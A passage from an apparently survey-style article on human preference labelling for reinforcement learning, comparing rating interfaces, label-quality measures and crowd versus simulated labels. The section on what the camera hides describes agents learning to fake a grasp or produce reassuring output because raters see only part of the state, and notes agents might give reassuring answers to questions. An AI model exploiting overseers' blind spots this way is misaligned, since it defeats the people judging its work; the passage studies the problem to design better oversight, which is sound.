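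A ranking of four can carry 4.6 times as much information as a choice between two, but it takes longer. Based on times estimated from Ou and colleagues' experiment, the ratio per minute might fall to about 2.7 for summaries (4.1 bits compared with 1.5) and 1.5 for photographs (12.7 bits compared with 8.5). If people rank less accurately than they compare pairs, the ratio for photographs could easily fall below 1.

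Lists are probably most useful when generating a new set of options is slow or expensive, because the program has to learn as much as possible from each round. They also suit short clips that differ clearly and can play side by side. One-second clips may be more like photographs in this respect, while a long trajectory, which the rater has to follow and remember, may be more like a summary. A list of three nine-second handovers takes 27 seconds to watch one at a time, before any replays.

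Pairs are a safer choice for long or subtle behaviour and for raters who tire easily, provided the program asks a limited number of questions. This is consistent with Kompatscher and colleagues' study, in which the experts produced more labels with an interface for groups of clips but found pairs easier to use. For people who find every click physically difficult, the number of actions may matter more than either measure of information. A short questionnaire or a spoken comment could establish their main preferences before any comparisons begin.

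## How the quality of collected preferences is measured

A designer choosing between pairs, lists and groups needs a way to compare the quality of the resulting labels. Researchers have at least six measures, but labels can score perfectly on most of them and still teach an agent the wrong behaviour.

### What each measure can detect

**Agreement with the true reward.** Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function "generates" a person's preferences if the person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. By this definition, a label is correct if it matches the reward's ordering, and Kompatscher and colleagues counted errors this way in their expert study. The measure treats all mistakes alike, so choosing a 99-point clip over a 100-point clip counts the same as choosing a 10-point clip over it. It also requires that somebody has already written the reward function. For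 the backflip task, Christiano and colleagues could only describe the goal in words and have a person judge how well the agent met it.

**Consistency on repeated pairs** is how often a rater makes the same choice when they see a pair again. Lyu and colleagues used this measure to test FARPLS. It reveals slips and changing criteria without needing a true reward for comparison. But a rater who always presses the left arrow will score 100% if the two clips stay in the same positions, and 0% if the program swaps them when it repeats a pair.

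**Agreement between raters.** Two careful raters who each make independent errors on 10% of pairs will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Two raters who ignore the clips and press the left arrow nine times out of ten will also agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater presses each key. If the better clip is on the left half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 for the careful raters and kappa is 0.64. For the other two, $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is 0. Kappa may still be low either because raters are careless or because they want different things.

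**Circular preferences.** If a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function is consistent with all three answers. When answers are random, a quarter of triples are circular. When there is a clear true order and a 10% error rate, 9% are. The check misses most single errors. If the true order is A, B, C, only reversing the answer for A and C creates a circle, while reversing either of the other two answers produces a different consistent order. The check also requires answers to all three pairs, which a program that picks pairs by disagreement may never request.

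**Prediction of held-out labels.** Christiano and colleagues kept about 37% of the labels out of each reward model's training data and used them to prevent overfitting. Accuracy on held-out labels also gives some information about the raters, since no model can predict random answers. If raters reverse 10% of their answers at random, even a perfect reward model will predict only 90% of the held-out labels. With group comparisons, the program should hold out whole verdicts, because splitting the labels from one verdict between training and held-out data will make the score too high.

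The return of the trained policy is the measure closest to what a designer cares about, but it depends on the learning algorithm as well as the labels. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, two algorithms learned from the same human ratings of Hopper, and the agents they produced had average returns of 1,410 and 724.

The same paper uses an alternative called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how similarly the learned reward and the true reward rank a set of trajectories. It takes less computation because it doesn't require training an agent. However, it covers only the trajectories in the set, and an agent may later find behaviour outside it that the learned reward scores far too high.

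### A consistent rater who is wrong

Suppose a robot's goal is to travel as far forward as possible, but the rater thinks the goal is good posture and always prefers the clip in which the robot leans less.

| Clip | Distance | Lean from vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 4 m | 20° |
| Walking | 3 m | 10° |
| Shuffling | 1 m | 5° |
| Standing still | 0 m | 0° |

Preferences can be consistent on repeated pairs, free of cycles, shared between raters and easy for a reward model to predict, yet still be wrong. Suppose a rater compares all six pairs of four clips of a robot that is meant to run, but mistakenly judges them by posture. The rater gives the same answers every time, and the answers contain no cycles. A second rater with the same misunderstanding agrees on every pair, and a reward model that has learned to score posture predicts every held-out label. Yet all six answers are wrong,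 and an agent trained on them will learn to stand still. A third rater who understands the goal but presses the wrong key on one pair in ten will look worse on all four measures, but will probably teach the robot to run.

A short calculation in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* explains why the two kinds of mistake differ so much. The method trains the reward model to rank trajectories in the same order as the rater's scores. Let $\hat{R}$ be the rank the model predicts for a trajectory, $c$ the rating it receives, and $\mu$ the average rating it would receive over many attempts. The expected squared error is

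$$E\left[(\hat{R}-c)^2\right] = (\hat{R}-\mu)^2 + \text{Var}(c)$$

The model cannot change the second term, so its best prediction is the average rating for each trajectory. Suppose one trajectory receives ratings of 2, 3 and 4, and a worse one receives 0, 1 and 3. The worse trajectory's highest rating is above the better one's lowest, but the averages are 1.3 and 3, so the model still learns the right order. If raters misunderstand the goal, the averages are in the wrong order, and collecting more ratings makes the model fit that wrong order more closely.

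### Crowd labels compared with simulated ones

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected the largest of these label sets in *Uni-RLHF*. They built a labelling platform and paid about 100 people to compare clips from 30 tasks. The workers were aged 18 to 45 and had no background in reinforcement learning or robotics research.

The researchers gave workers five examples with detailed explanations, mixed in some pairs that experts had already labelled, and discarded labels from work that fell below a set accuracy on those pairs. They also reviewed the labels during collection and rewrote the task descriptions where workers seemed confused. In a test on a left-turn driving task, the examples and the filter each significantly increased workers' agreement with the experts, which reached 98% when both were used.

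That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the filter removes people who disagree with the experts, who were the paper's authors. If the experts had overlooked something about good driving, the filter would have removed the workers who noticed it. The figure also comes from a single task.

Yuan and colleagues then trained agents on fixed recordings, using rewards learned from the crowd's labels or from a simulated rater. The table shows average scores on nine datasets of walking, running and hopping robots, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are standard algorithms for learning from recordings. The reward model was either a simple network, which scores each step separately, or a transformer, which can take the rest of the clip into account.

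| Algorithm | True reward | Simulated labels, simple model | Crowd labels, simple model | Simulated labels, transformer | Crowd labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

Agents trained with IQL scored about the same on crowd labels as on simulated ones. With TD3BC, agents trained on crowd labels scored 23 points worse under the simple reward model and 8 points better under the transformer. The crowd labels were the same in both cases, so a researcher who tried only one combination could have concluded that they were either worse or better than simulated labels. Results vary even more on individual datasets. On one set of Hopper recordings, IQL agents trained on crowd labels scored 87 with the simple model and 23 with the transformer. Each score is an average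 of only three runs.

Scores on the Walker recordings that include expert behaviour are a poor measure of label quality, because an agent can score well by imitating the expert. IQL scored between 109 and 112 on these recordings with every source of reward.

With 2,000 labelled pairs per game, the crowd's labels gave a higher average score than simulated labels in each of five Atari games. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. The gap was clear in Breakout (33.5 compared with 3.0) and fairly large in Qbert (about 11,300 compared with 8,200). The crowd's labels gave a slightly higher score than the true reward in Qbert, but less than half its score in Breakout.

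Yuan and colleagues suggest that simulated raters are short-sighted because they add up the reward within a clip, while people judge where the behaviour is heading. This fits the delivery-van experiments, in which untrained people's preferences followed regret more closely than partial return. But Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not account for the TD3BC result with the simple model.

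### Labels that depart from the true reward

The five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* used 400 comparisons to teach a simulated robot arm to open a window. They sometimes preferred the clip with the lower displayed total, and the paper suggests one reason is that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. The environment's reward for this task combines how close the robot's hand is to the handle with how far the window is open, so it has no term for clumsiness.

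The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not report how often these choices occurred. Agreement with the true reward would also be a poor measure here, because the displayed totals would raise agreement on the pairs that were hardest to judge.

The trained arm learned faster than one trained with PEBBLE, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the labels, because a good starting reward can hide the effect of many bad ones. The arm's training started with a rough hand-written reward for moving the hand towards the object, and used preferences only to correct it. In simulations of a button-pressing task with 10% of labels reversed, agents succeeded 99% of the time when they had a hand-written reward of this kind and 16% of the time when they had only the labels. With 15% reversed, the rates were 46% and 2%.

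The eight raters in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* often gave different scores to trajectories with similar returns. The paper treats this as a sign that the raters had preferences the environment's reward does not capture. A simpler possible explanation is that they were following the study's instructions, which said that slow, controlled movement was better than fast, unstable movement. For Reacher, the instructions also ranked staying close to the target throughout as best, followed by reaching it several times, then reaching it once and leaving.

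Reacher's usual reward depends mainly on the distance from the target at each step. Suppose one arm spends half its time on the target and half 10 cm away, while another stays 5 cm away the whole time. Their average distances are equal, so their returns are about the same. One rater could follow the instructions and favour the second arm for staying close throughout, while another could rate it lower for never reaching the target.

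Ratings also vary because participants chose their own scales, which had between 4 and 12 levels, and could add a new lowest level if they saw an even worse clip. A rating of 2 could therefore mean different things to two people, or to the same person at the start and end of a session. Some participants put only one trajectory in certain levels, which leaves very little data for estimating what those levels meant to them.

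### What the camera hides

Better instructions can correct a rater's misunderstanding of the task. OpenAI's 2017 example posed a harder problem, because the raters understood the task but the camera's angle made a robot hand look as if it was holding an object when it wasn't. Careful raters would have approved of the clip repeatedly and agreed with each other, and a reward model could have predicted their answers. Only information missing from the clip, such as the positions of the fingers, would have exposed the mistake.

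Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that raters see only part of the state, form a belief about what happened, and judge each clip by the return they expect given that belief. Ordinary RLHF then learns the return that behaviour appears to earn, and with unlimited comparisons the agent ends up maximising this apparent return instead of the true one.

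Let $J$ be a policy's average true return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent return. The two differ by the amount that raters overestimate some trajectories, on average, and underestimate others:

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

Suppose that in the grasping case, holding the object is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0. A robot that really tries to grasp it succeeds 60% of the time and visibly fails otherwise. A robot that fakes the grasp always appears to succeed. Raters who see an apparent grasp think it is 90% likely to be real, so they value it at 9.

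| Policy | True return $J$ | Overestimate $E^{+}$ | Underestimate $E^{-}$ | Apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to grasp | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Faking the grasp | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Training will favour faking. More sceptical raters would not change this, because real and fake grasps look identical and raters would mark both down equally. If raters thought only half of apparent grasps were real, the apparent returns would be 3 for trying and 5 for faking.

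The central theorem of Lang and colleagues follows from the same equation. It compares the truly best policy with the one that appears best, in cases where neither policy is best by both standards and each state always produces the same picture. The policy that appears best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$, so its $E^{+} - E^{-}$ must be larger. Raters must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

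Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. By their definitions, faking the grasp counts as both, though the first name describes it better. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Their example of overjustification alone is an assistant that installs software. A successful installation normally prints no message, so a suspicious user may think the assistant skipped it. The assistant learns to print a long log the user doesn't want, because the user can then see that it did the work.

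Lang and colleagues prove that knowing what raters believe sometimes lets a program correct for the camera, but not always. In the grasping example, the program can learn from the labels only that an apparent grasp is worth 9 on average. The true values could be 10 for a real grasp and 0 for a fake one, or 9 for each, or 0 for a real grasp and 90 for a fake one. All three sets give the same average and would lead to the same answers, however many comparisons the raters made, so the program could settle on the third set and train the robot to fake grasps.

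Lang and colleagues also tried the correction on four small software-installation examples with simulated raters. The ordinary method learned the wrong policy in all four. The corrected method learned the right one in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. They knew the simulated raters' beliefs exactly, which nobody would with real people.

### Displays that could show more

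The simplest remedy is to change what raters see. OpenAI's white lines helped raters judge depth, and a second camera to the side of the robot would probably have been more reliable. Either change makes real and fake grasps look different, whereas collecting more comparisons from the original angle does not.

A display can also include information that is not visible in the video. A simulator records every contact between objects, so an interface could mark the frames in which both fingers touch the object. FARPLS already does something similar with its buttons for replaying collisions. However, the designer has to anticipate what the video will hide. For example, a contact marker would show that a hand only appears to hold a cup, but not that it is gripping the cup hard enough to crack it.

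Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements based on partial information with a few based on full information, which take more effort to collect. In a session of 400 comparisons, the program could show 40 of the pairs again with extra camera angles and sensor readings. If the rater changed four of those 40 answers, the ordinary video would have misled the rater on about 10% of pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 23%. Some of the changes would be ordinary inconsistency, so the program should also repeat a few pairs without the extra information.

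They also propose letting raters question the agent about things they cannot see. This would help most in complicated environments, where nobody can list the relevant details in advance. But raters would need a reason to trust the answers, and an agent trained to look good might learn to give reassuring ones. Questioning the simulator would be safer, as long as raters knew what to ask.

### Error or information

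Most studies count a label as an error when it contradicts the true reward. This is reasonable for testing a tool on a simple task where the reward captures the goal well. It makes less sense as a general rule, because people collect preferences when they doubt they can write a good reward.

The driving tasks in *Uni-RLHF* show that labels can agree less with a written reward and still train better agents. Yuan and colleagues wrote a reward with eight parts, including penalties for various kinds of bad driving. On the left-turn task, agents succeeded 53% of the time when trained on this reward, 52% when trained on simulated labels that followed it perfectly, and 70% when trained on the crowd's labels. The usual measure counts every crowd label that disagreed with the simulated ones as an error. In the other two scenarios, agents trained on the crowd's labels did somewhat worse than those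 trained on the written reward (62% compared with 71%, and 80% compared with 85%).

Raters who approved of the fake grasp also departed from the true reward, but they were mistaken. Agreement between raters can't distinguish mistakes from real preferences, because raters can share either. A better test is whether a rater would give the same answer after seeing all the relevant information. A rater who learns that the hand is empty will presumably withdraw their approval, while one who prefers a smooth movement to a clumsy one will probably still prefer it after seeing the sensor readings.

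Asking raters about separate attributes could also help designers find gaps in the reward. Yuan and colleagues' platform lets raters compare two clips on attributes such as speed, stride and torso height, one at a time. If a rater prefers the clip with the lower return and consistently marks it as better on one attribute, the designer can check whether the reward includes that attribute. If it doesn't, the reward may be incomplete.

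The volunteers in the window-opening study nearly passed the first test, since the screen showed each clip's return when they chose the clip with the lower return. They may not have looked at the numbers, and nobody asked them to explain individual choices. But if they did look, counting those labels as errors would discard the part of their judgement that the reward function could not provide.
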